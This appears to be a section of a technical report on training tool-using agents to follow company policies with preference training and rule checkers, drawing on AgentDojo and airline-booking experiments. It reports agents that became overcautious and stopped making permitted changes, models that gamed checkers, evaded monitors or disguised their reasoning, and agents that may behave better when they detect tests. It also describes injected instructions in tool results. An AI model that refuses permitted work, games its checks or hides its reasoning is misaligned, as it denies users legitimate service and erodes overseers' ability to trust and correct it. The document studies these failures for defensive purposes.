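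Good examples can also teach an agent to avoid acting. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that stock refusals in public training data taught a small model not to call tools. Its score on one set of tool-calling tests fell from 88.0 to 31.4, and removing the refusals brought it back to 84.8. An operator's clean successes will include many refusals, because refusing is the right outcome for a forbidden request. The trainer therefore also needs enough successes on permitted requests.

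### Preferring one attempt to another

The usual method of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It measures how much more or less likely each attempt has become since training began, then widens the difference between the two. For each pair, the trainer minimises

loss = −log σ(β × gap)

gap = log(clean attempt's probability now / at the start) − log(violating attempt's probability now / at the start)

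The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. At the start of training, the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the gap grows in favour of the clean attempt, and once the gap is wide, the pair has little further effect on training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the clean and violating attempts, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the clean attempt becomes half as likely and the violating attempt a tenth as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The lost probability must go to some other behaviour, which could be a refusal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its experiments with single-token answers, when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite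 of the preferred answer.

When a pair contains two complete conversations, they differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends finding two attempts that reached the same state and then diverged, and pairing only the next actions. For the basic economy customer, both attempts would have reached the point where the agent has stated the upgrade price. The preferred action would be to ask the customer to confirm, and the rejected action would be to upgrade the ticket immediately.

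### Recorded attempts and online training

In online reinforcement learning, the current version of the agent produces new attempts throughout training. Rejection sampling and preference training can instead use a fixed set of recorded attempts, but the trainer can also replace these during training, so the distinction is one of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version of preference training in which the model that produces the attempts is synchronised with the model being trained every s updates, so training is fully online when s = 1.

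Training on fresh attempts from the current model seems to help, although the evidence comes from maths. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained it only on the correct ones. One model's average score on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. It reached 56.1% when they corrected for the difference between the model that wrote the answers and the one being updated. Training with group-relative advantages reached 56.3%, and repeated preference training reached 48.8%.

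Chaudhry found a larger difference when sampling only once, from the untrained model. On problems the untrained model sometimes solved, rejection sampling gave 66.9% accuracy and online training gave 77.8%. Resampling from the current model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of this 10.9-point gap. The rest of the gap could come from the failed answers, which only online training used, or from online training's much more frequent resampling.

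Preferences can also supply the reward for online training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare each pair of attempts in a group of four and pick the safer one. Each attempt's reward includes its number of wins, from 0 to 3. The judge can rank an immediate refusal above an attempt that stops only after an unsafe step, even if both end in the same state. But the judge is a learned model, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

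With fixed recordings, the checker looks for policy violations before training starts, so a person can read the flagged attempts and remove false alarms. The agent also can't explore gaps in the checker during training, though it can still learn from any violation the checker missed in the recordings.

### The AgentDojo experiment

Yu's Policy-Verified Self-Training is the most direct test of whether violations work as negative examples. Yu trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks, in which an attacker has planted instructions in the tool results. The NOMOS gate was the checker.

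Yu reserved 30% of the users' tasks for testing and collected 2,351 attempts at the others, with and without attacks. The first stage of training was rejection sampling on 158 clean successes, with at most eight per task. The second was preference training on 113 pairs. In each pair, the preferred attempt was a clean success and the rejected one was a violating attempt at the same task, cut off right after the first turn that contained a forbidden call. An extra loss term rewarded making the preferred attempt more likely, which works against likelihood displacement.

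The table gives results with the gate off on about 240 combinations of unseen user tasks and attacks. All four versions with negative examples started from the agent trained on attempts filtered by success and checker and used clean successes as their preferred attempts.

| Training | Negatives with a violation | Violating trajectories | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
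| None | | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Filtering by success alone | | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Filtering by success and checker | | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Negatives chosen by the gate | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Negatives from any failure | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Negatives from failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Negatives from successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

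Adding the checker to the filter made little difference, because most successful attempts were already compliant. The checker was much more useful for choosing negative examples. The same checker supplied both the training labels and the violation counts, so an agent that had learned the checker's mistakes would have a low violation count. But the benchmark measures successful attacks separately, and these almost disappeared too.

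### What the other negatives rule out

The control agent, trained on failures without a violation, tests whether preference training improves compliance whatever the negatives contain. It doesn't seem to, since this agent broke rules about as often as the filtered agent it started from. The control had 73 pairs and the gate-chosen set had 113, but when Yu cut the gate-chosen set to 73, the violation rate was still only 6.2%. The two sets also drew on different settings, with just 6 banking pairs in the control and 30 in the full gate-chosen set, and cutting the gate-chosen set did not correct for that.

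Using any failure as a negative tests whether the checker needs to choose the negatives. The result, 20.2%, is between the other two, and Yu attributes this to the 55% of negatives that happened to contain violations. The drop in violations relative to the filtered agent was about half the drop with gate-chosen negatives, and this agent completed the most user tasks. A company without a checker might not do as well, because both stages of training used clean successes that the gate had selected.

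The version trained on successful attacks tests whether the agent only needs to learn to resist attackers. It stopped attacks as well as the gate-chosen version did but broke policy about twice as often. AgentDojo marks only attacks that reach their goal, whereas the gate flags every call its rules forbid. The difference in policy violations is less certain than it appears in the table. On the 230 combinations that every version completed without a technical error, it was 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 28.9).

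Yu also cut the rejected attempts at different points in these versions. The gate-chosen ones ended at the forbidden call, while the others ended at a random turn, which can come before any violation. When the gate-chosen attempts were also cut at random, violations rose from 9.2% to 16.9%, with one training run of each. On the 230 shared combinations, the difference was 6.9 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 17.3, so cutting at the forbidden call may help a lot or hardly at all. For the successful attacks, cutting at the first write call made no clear difference, probably because that call wasn't always the forbidden one.

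The evidence is stronger for choosing the right attempts, because even with random cuts, training on negatives chosen by the gate left fewer violations than training on negatives from any failure. In single runs, as few as 28 pairs lowered violations to 17.3%, and 56 pairs lowered them to 11.8%.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by about as much, from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. The larger model's completion rate on travel tasks also halved in one run, from 33.3% to 16.7%, a loss not visible in its overall rate. Yu acknowledges, based on tool-use counts and matched contexts, that part of the improvement comes from avoiding regulated actions. Some of the improvement did carry over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks.

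All of this is one author's work on two small models from the same family. Four of the trained versions of the larger model had three training runs each, but most other results come from a single run. Yu also wrote the policies for two of the three settings knowing the benchmark's attacks. Yu defines the reward r = u − λv but didn't train any agent on it directly, so the study can't show whether sorting attempts works better than subtracting a penalty during online training.

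Kovalenko and Redchych's results suggest otherwise. They trained small models on correct recordings of office tasks, which raised one model's success on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%. They then added negative examples that included policy violations, using either preference training or direct suppression of the bad actions. Neither method did better than training on the correct recordings alone in any test with unfamiliar tasks or tools.

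Two differences between the studies might explain this, though nobody has tested which one matters. First, many of Kovalenko and Redchych's negatives were altered versions of correct recordings, containing mistakes their model may rarely have made, whereas Yu's came from the agent's own attempts. Second, Yu's filtered agent still broke rules in 28.8% of trajectories, so there was more left to correct.

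### The airline agent that stopped acting

The same approach failed on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Yu first trained the agent on compliant recordings, mostly from a larger model, then on 91 preference pairs labelled using 16 hand-written airline rules. The test ran each of 20 tasks three times.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Write calls per conversation | Write calls that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
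| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| After training on compliant recordings | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| Then preference training with the rules | 31.7% | 0 | none made |
| Then preference training without the rules | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |

After preference training with the rules, the agent made no write calls in 60 conversations. It still passed 19 of them, compared with 13 for the untrained agent, because the correct outcome in many airline tasks is an unchanged database. Judged only by its pass rate and number of violations, the agent would have seemed moderately successful and fully compliant.

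Yu argues that the airline's success check already catches most forbidden changes, so the checker adds little information about successful attempts, and that the rejected attempts consisted largely of the same kinds of write call that other tasks require. The way Yu built the pairs supports this explanation. The rules apply only to write calls, so every rejected example contained at least one, and the agent could avoid everything it had learned to disfavour by making none. The loss also fell unusually fast, to 0.44 after four steps, compared with 0.65 for the version trained without the rules, which suggests that the agent had found an easy way to tell preferred examples from rejected ones.

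This can't be the whole explanation, because preference training without the rules also halved the number of write calls. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, but Yu doesn't report whether the preferred attempts became less likely.

Preference training can work on these tasks. Tang (2026) paired the actions at which a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged (*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*). Tang also used the benchmark's labels to remove some pairs in which the rejected action was correct, which helps protect the write calls a task needs. After training on 161 pairs, a 9-billion-parameter agent improved on 12 airline tasks and got worse on 7. Tang trained for task success, not compliance, and used the same tasks for training and testing, so the result shows only that the method can work without making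 the agent passive.

Tang tried 16 training configurations. The ones that made preferred actions less likely than at the start did badly, even when the gap between preferred and rejected actions was wide. A trainer can monitor the likelihood of preferred actions and the number of permitted write calls during training, and stop before the agent becomes useless.

Adding pairs in which the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal might also help. For the basic economy task, the trainer could pair the confirmed upgrade with the attempt that refused everything. Yu's method never produces such a pair, because a refusal contains no violation. Liu used such pairs to reduce ToolRLA's unnecessary refusals, but nobody has reported trying them on the airline tasks.

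### Keeping the gate after training

A company that trains an agent with a gate's verdicts must decide whether to keep the gate on after training. Yu tested the AgentDojo agent with the gate on and off. When on, the gate intervened in 39.2% of the untrained agent's trajectories and 8.8% of the trained agent's, and no attack succeeded against either.

The main argument for keeping the gate is that the trained agent still attempts forbidden calls. With the gate off, about 9% of its trajectories contained a violation. Training only makes such calls less likely, whereas the gate blocks every call its rules forbid, including those prompted by an attack the agent has never seen.

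Yu and colleagues report that the gate takes microseconds to reach each decision, while a gate that queried a language model before each write call made conversations 74% longer on average. Blocking legitimate work is a bigger drawback than the delay. Turning the gate on lowered the share of user tasks the trained agent completed from 40.0% to 36.0%. But in the airline setting, where a blocked agent can often correct itself, the gate raised the untrained agent's pass rate from 21.7% to 30.0%.

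The gate can't catch violations that its rules miss, and an agent trained on its verdicts may not learn to avoid them. One attack succeeded against the agent trained on failures without a violation, even though the gate was on. The attacker had told the agent to add a calendar entry, and the gate allowed it because the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. A company that keeps the gate still needs a separate way to find missed violations, such as having people review a sample of write calls.

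A fall in interventions does not prove that the agent has learned the policy either. The airline agent that made no write calls, for example, would never have triggered the gate.

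## Whether the agent learns the rule, avoids the action or satisfies only the checker

The airline agent that stopped making write calls committed no violations, but an agent that applied every rule correctly wouldn't commit any either, so the violation rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. The company wants the agent to follow the rule where it applies, but that is only one of at least four changes in behaviour that can lower the rate.

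| What the agent has learned | Example: the ban on changing basic economy flights | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| To apply the rule | It looks up the cabin, refuses on basic economy and changes economy flights | Its decisions change with the cabin and with the wording of the policy |
| To avoid the action | It refuses flight changes on every ticket | It makes fewer permitted changes than before |
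| One fixed policy | It decides correctly, but keeps refusing after the airline lifts the ban | Its decisions stay the same when the policy in its prompt changes |
| To satisfy the checker | It breaks the rule in a way that the checker doesn't flag | A second checker or a person finds violations that the training checker passed |

One agent can apply some rules and avoid the actions that others regulate, so a test has to look at each rule separately.

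An agent could satisfy the checker for the confirmation rule without following the rule. On the airline tasks, the gate that Yu used accepts a write call if the customer's latest message is affirmative. An agent could ask "Shall I look into that for you?", receive a yes, and upgrade the ticket without mentioning the price. The gate would accept the upgrade, although the policy requires the agent to list the details before asking for confirmation.

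### Choosing between a permitted and a forbidden call

As part of the AgentDojo experiment, Yu tested directly whether the agent applies a rule or avoids the action. Yu took 41 conversations from the training tasks and stopped each at a point where the agent could call a regulated tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target, such as the recipient of a bank payment. The agent then wrote its next turn with randomness switched off, and the gate checked any call it made.

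Before training, the 8-billion-parameter agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of these contexts. After training on negatives chosen by the gate, it made none. Permitted calls rose from 19.5% to 24.4%, whereas they would have fallen if the agent had simply stopped using the tools. The underlying counts are less encouraging than these percentages.

| Agent | Permitted call | Forbidden call | No call |
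|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| After training on clean successes | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Then negatives chosen by the gate | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| The same, cut at a random turn | 7 | 0 | 34 |
| Then failures without a violation | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Then successful attacks, cut at the first write call | 17 | 6 | 18 |

Over the whole of training, 23 forbidden calls gave way to 2 more permitted calls and 21 more cases in which the agent made no call. Preference training looks better when measured from the agent it started with. On that comparison, 17 forbidden calls gave way to 6 more permitted calls and 11 more cases without a call. The agent did learn to discriminate, but it learned to hold back more often. (Holding back isn't always avoidance, because the test covers a single turn and the agent could look something up before acting.)

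The pattern also differs by tool. All 10 permitted calls were payments, scheduled payments or emails. In the contexts that involved hotel bookings or calendar events, the agent never made the call, even though a permitted target was available. It seems to have learned the rule for the payment and email tools but learned to avoid the hotel and calendar tools altogether.

The finding of zero forbidden calls in 41 contexts is uncertain. Thirteen of the 41 conversation openings also occurred in the agent's negative examples, and ten of those were identical up to and including the forbidden call. Even without this overlap, if the contexts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The 4-billion-parameter agent provides a cleaner test because its negative examples shared no openings with the contexts. Its forbidden calls also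 fell from 8 to zero, while its permitted calls rose from 6 to 10.

The agent that learned from successful attacks made the most permitted calls but still made 6 forbidden ones. Each of these results comes from one training run, so a difference of two or three contexts means little.

### Permitted calls that disappeared

The avoidance is easier to see over whole conversations on unseen tasks. In banking, payments that the gate allowed fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories, or from 11 payments to 1 in 45 trajectories.

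The 11 lost payments may include some that the user never wanted, because the gate allows any payment to someone already in the account's history, even one that an attacker requested. The agent's success rate on banking tasks that need a write call stayed at 25%, which suggests that the lost payments hadn't been completing many tasks.

That explanation does not fit the travel results. Allowed calendar events fell from 16.7 per 100 trajectories to none, although both of the travel test tasks that need a write call require a calendar event. Each task was paired with seven attacks, which gave 14 runs. The agent completed the task in 9 of them before training and in none afterwards. Across all three settings, success on tasks that need a write call barely changed, because a gain on office tasks offset the loss.

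The agent had not become passive in general, because it still created and added to files almost as often as before, with tools that no rule restricts. Li and Shi had found that a penalty without an outcome reward made agents stop trying, so they counted productive actions to check for the same problem.

### Why permitted examples were not enough

Yu's explanation for the avoidance is that the training data must show a regulated action in both permitted and forbidden contexts for the agent to learn the rule. If every payment in the training examples occurs in a rejected attempt, "never pay anyone" fits the examples as well as "pay only people the user has named", and nothing pushes the agent towards the second rule. A permitted payment in a preferred attempt would fit only the second rule.

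To see whether the data met this condition, Yu counted permitted uses of each write tool in the compliant attempts among 3,345 recordings and found no permitted payments. Payments failed the condition because of a mistake in the checker. The agent had sometimes paid a bill successfully in one training task, but the faulty payment rule described earlier kept those attempts out of the preferred examples.

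The travel recordings contained 25 permitted uses of calendar events, which met the condition, but the agent still stopped creating them, so meeting the condition is not sufficient. One possible reason is an imbalance in the training pairs. If 100 pairs reject a forbidden call and 5 prefer a permitted one, an agent that never makes the call chooses correctly in about 95% of the pairs. *Connect the Dots* predicted the same kind of shortcut from unbalanced tasks, using a simplified model.

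Yu tested this explanation by rebuilding the pairs so that each tool had at most twice as many negatives as permitted uses. The agent then completed 43.9% of user tasks, up from 40.0%, and 11.0% of its trajectories contained a violation. But the improvement came from the office tasks. The completion rate on travel tasks stayed at 16.7%, and the agent still completed none that needed a write call, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation either.

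Where the trainer cuts the rejected attempt may also matter. In the matched contexts, cutting at the forbidden call left 10 permitted calls, compared with 7 after a random cut. A more direct remedy would be to train on matched pairs, preferring the permitted call to the forbidden one in the same context. Yu used such pairs only for testing, so nobody knows how well training on them would work.

The comparison with unrestricted tools doesn't help settle the question. File creation had 81 permitted uses, and the agent still created files after training. But no rule ever penalised file creation, so the agent would probably have kept doing it even with far fewer permitted uses.

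### Rules outside the training set

An agent that has memorised its training policy should do badly under unfamiliar rules. Yu trained one version of the agent on only banking and travel tasks, then tested it on office tasks, which have their own four rules. The share of trajectories containing a violation fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Training on all three settings lowered it to 14.1%, so most of the benefit carried over to the unfamiliar rules.

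The office rules were partly familiar because they share two conditions and two tools with the travel rules. Most of the improvement was on those tools. The share of trajectories with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. On tools found only in the office setting, forbidden email deletions disappeared, but the share of trajectories with a forbidden file deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

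Yu interprets this as the transfer of a habit the policies have in common, which is not to act on a target the user hasn't named. The habit is useful if the next policy contains the same principle, but it would be a nuisance to a company that deliberately lets its agent contact people listed in a file. Yu did not test the agent under a policy that reversed the principle, so the results don't show whether the agent would drop the habit when told to.

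*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* shows that training an agent to memorise a policy can fail. Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on worked examples under one policy, replacing the policy text in the prompt with an identifier. After 30,000 examples, the model completed 36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. When the researchers overrode some of the rules, the trained model completed 0% of tasks, regardless of the number of training examples. It still followed general instructions about as well as before, so it had not lost the ability to follow a prompt. Further training on the policy text raised the completion rate under overridden rules to 25%.

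This is an extreme case because the model had to rely on memory, whereas an operator's agent normally has the policy in its prompt. The study also used supervised training. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, a method that adds reinforcement learning handled policy updates better than its baselines did.

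### AgentLTL and unfamiliar procedures

Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 tasks built from 15 simple procedures, instead of on one policy. Each procedure needs three to seven tool calls, and some involve a choice between tools, such as sending even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another. To discourage the model from memorising sequences, they varied each tool's role and sometimes added an extra call at the beginning or end.

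The model attempted each task 16 times and learned from group-relative advantages. Half of the reward was the AgentLTL compliance score, a quarter depended on whether the answer was correct, and a quarter depended on how closely the sequence of calls resembled a correct solution. The table shows the results on tasks the model had not trained on.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
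|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures with new values (83) | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Familiar procedures with an extra call (100) | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Unfamiliar procedures (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

On unfamiliar procedures, accuracy rose by 38 points (15 more correct tasks out of 39) and compliance by 17.5 points. With renamed tools, accuracy rose by the same amount, but compliance rose by only 12.5 points.

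These results are evidence against memorisation of tool names or fixed sequences. They are also evidence against over-avoidance, since the constraints require certain calls and the model can't get the right answer without them. The average number of calls changed little on these tests, but on a larger benchmark of 360 tasks it fell from 50.5 to 9.1, while accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The untrained model had been repeating calls without making progress. Longer runs have more chances to break a rule about order, so part of the compliance gain on that benchmark may come from the trained model no longer repeating calls in this way.

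The tasks leave out much of what makes an operator policy difficult. The artificial tools always return the expected result, and none of the constraints is ambiguous. More importantly, following the procedure is also how the model gets the right answer, and no customer asks it to break a rule, whereas an airline agent often has to disappoint a customer to comply. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they trained only one small model and that its gains may not carry over to less predictable tools. Even in the synthetic setting, the model never completed a task that combined nested loops with branching.

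Another weakness of the compliance figures is that they come from the same score that supplied half of the reward, so they can't show whether the model learned to exploit gaps in the constraints. The accuracy figures make widespread exploitation unlikely, although correctness was also part of the reward.

### Passing the checker while breaking the rule

If the training checker also measures the final result, it will miss any violation that it failed to penalise. Ignoring false alarms,

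measured violation rate = catch rate × true violation rate

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 40% of its attempts before training, and the checker catches 90% of those violations. The measured violation rate is 36% before training and 4.5% after. If the checker still catches 90% of violations, the true rate has fallen to 5%. But if the agent has shifted to violations that the checker catches only 15% of the time, the true rate is 30%. Distinguishing these cases requires a source of information other than the measured rate.

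In other areas of training, models do learn to satisfy only the checker. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. They also cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, in which penalising what a monitor found in a model's written reasoning could fail to stop the behaviour and lead the model to disguise its reasoning. Tool-using agents can do this too. During reinforcement learning, an agent exploited the first version of the checker for the Gaia2 benchmark.

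Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, show how a second checker can expose answers that satisfy only the first. They gave models logic puzzles in which the task is to find a general rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lax checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars before testing the answer, so a list of names fails but a general rule still works.

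They trained two identical models, one with each checker. When the lax checker supplied the reward, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept widening, whereas it stayed near zero when the strict checker supplied the reward. Logic puzzles are very different from customer service, but the same comparison would work for an operator policy. A violation rate that falls according to the training checker but not according to another checker would be a strong sign of exploitation.

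AgentDojo's separate count of successful attacks is a measurement of this kind, and in Yu's study it fell almost to zero. That drop is reassuring about attacks, but the count doesn't cover violations that help no attacker, such as creating an event the user didn't request.

### Training with one grader and testing with another

A limited search found no study that trained an agent on violations of a company's policy and then measured violations with an independent checker. The closest work concerns either task success or much simpler rules.

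*SeekJudge* (2026) trains computer-use agents on a judge's scores and tests them with separate rule-based checks of task success. On new tasks, these agents scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained on the rule-based checks. On the training tasks, the agents trained on the checks had the highest success rate by those checks. An agent's score on the measure used to train it can therefore overstate how well it performs on other tasks.

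Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, studied a problem closer to policy compliance. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the more authoritative of two conflicting instructions. They ranked the system's instructions highest, followed by those of the developer who builds the application, then the user's, then any text returned by tools. An operator's policy would normally be in the system or developer instructions.

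The rules in training were simple enough for a short program to check, such as "never reveal this PIN" or "include the word kiwi in your response". Another model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break them. To prevent blanket refusal, some training tasks contained requests that looked forbidden but were allowed, and refusing those counted as a failure. Language models, rather than programs, graded many of the later tests. The table shows the share of tests passed.

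| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer instruction against user | 83% | 95% |
| System instruction against developer | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust, developer instruction against user | 76% | 91% |
| TensorTrust, with the rule edited to permit the request | 91% | 90% |

The last two rows best distinguish the outcomes. TensorTrust is a separate benchmark, and in its edited version the instruction might, for example, allow the model to reveal its PIN. After training, the model resisted more of the forbidden requests and still granted nearly all of the permitted ones. A model that had learned to refuse whenever it saw a PIN would have failed the edited version. The rules also differed from task to task in training, so the trained model couldn't have done well by memorising one policy.

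This is encouraging evidence that training with program-based checks can teach a model to apply the rule it reads. But the rules concern short written answers, whereas an airline's agent has to combine several clauses with facts from a database before making a write call. The training also lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat answers, from 71% to 66%.

### A test protocol

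A trainer could combine these methods into one set of tests, run on the agent before and after training. The tests would centre on the matched pair of flight-change requests described earlier, one for a basic economy ticket and one for an economy ticket. The agent handles both requests under the original policy and again under a reversed one, which permits changes on basic economy and bans them on economy. The table shows what different agents would do.

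| Agent | Original, basic economy | Original, economy | Reversed, basic economy | Reversed, economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | Refuses | Changes | Changes | Refuses |
| Avoids flight changes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Memorised the original policy | Refuses | Changes | Refuses | Changes |
| Changes every flight | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Only the agent that applies the rule gets all four right. The other three get two right each, so an average score would not distinguish between avoidance, memorisation and ignoring the policy. The trainer therefore has to report the four results separately.

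A reversed rule may also confuse an agent that has memorised nothing, because it contradicts what the model had already learned about airlines. Comparing the results with the untrained agent's helps separate this confusion from the effect of training. Smaller edits avoid the problem. For example, if the cancellation period changes from 24 hours to 12, a customer who booked 18 hours ago should get a different answer.

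The trainer should also count permitted write calls as a share of permitted requests. Suppose an agent receives 100 permitted requests and 100 forbidden ones. Before training, it carries out 80 of the permitted requests and 40 of the forbidden ones. After training, it carries out 40 permitted requests and no forbidden ones. The share of write calls that break a rule has fallen from a third to zero, but the agent now carries out only half as many permitted requests. The count should include only calls that the customer requested, since a gate may also allow calls that nobody wanted. The trainer should report the share separately for each tool, because Yu's overall results did not show the complete loss of calendar events on the travel tasks.

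Someone who hasn't seen the training checker should write the second checker's rules directly from the policy. This reduces the risk that both checkers make the same mistake but doesn't remove it. In NOMOS, the compiled and hand-written rules both wrongly forbade cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets. A language-model judge is likely to make different mistakes from a program, which makes it more useful here than as a source of reward. The trainer can compare how much the violation rate falls under each checker, even if their absolute counts differ, and a person can read the conversations on which they disagree.

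The second checker loses its value if the trainer uses it to choose between versions of the agent, because the trainer will then tend to pick versions that exploit the second checker's errors as well. The gap that Helff and colleagues found appeared midway through training, so the trainer should run the second checker at intervals. If the trainer finds a fault this way and repairs the training checker, the next round needs new tests.

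Human reviewers should also read some conversations that both checkers passed. If they read 300 chosen at random and find no violations, the true violation rate among such conversations is probably below 1%. Finding none in 60 shows only that the rate is probably below 5%. Reviewers should also read a separate sample of higher-risk conversations, such as refunds and cancellations in which the customer pressed the agent. They shouldn't know which version of the agent produced each conversation.

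Even a careful reader can miss a violation. In the train puzzles, some models wrote their lists of names in the form of a logical rule, which looked like a real solution. Reviewers therefore need to see the tool calls and results as well as the messages, and should check whether the facts supported each write call. The sample should include conversations with real customers after deployment, because an agent that recognised simulated customers could behave better with them.
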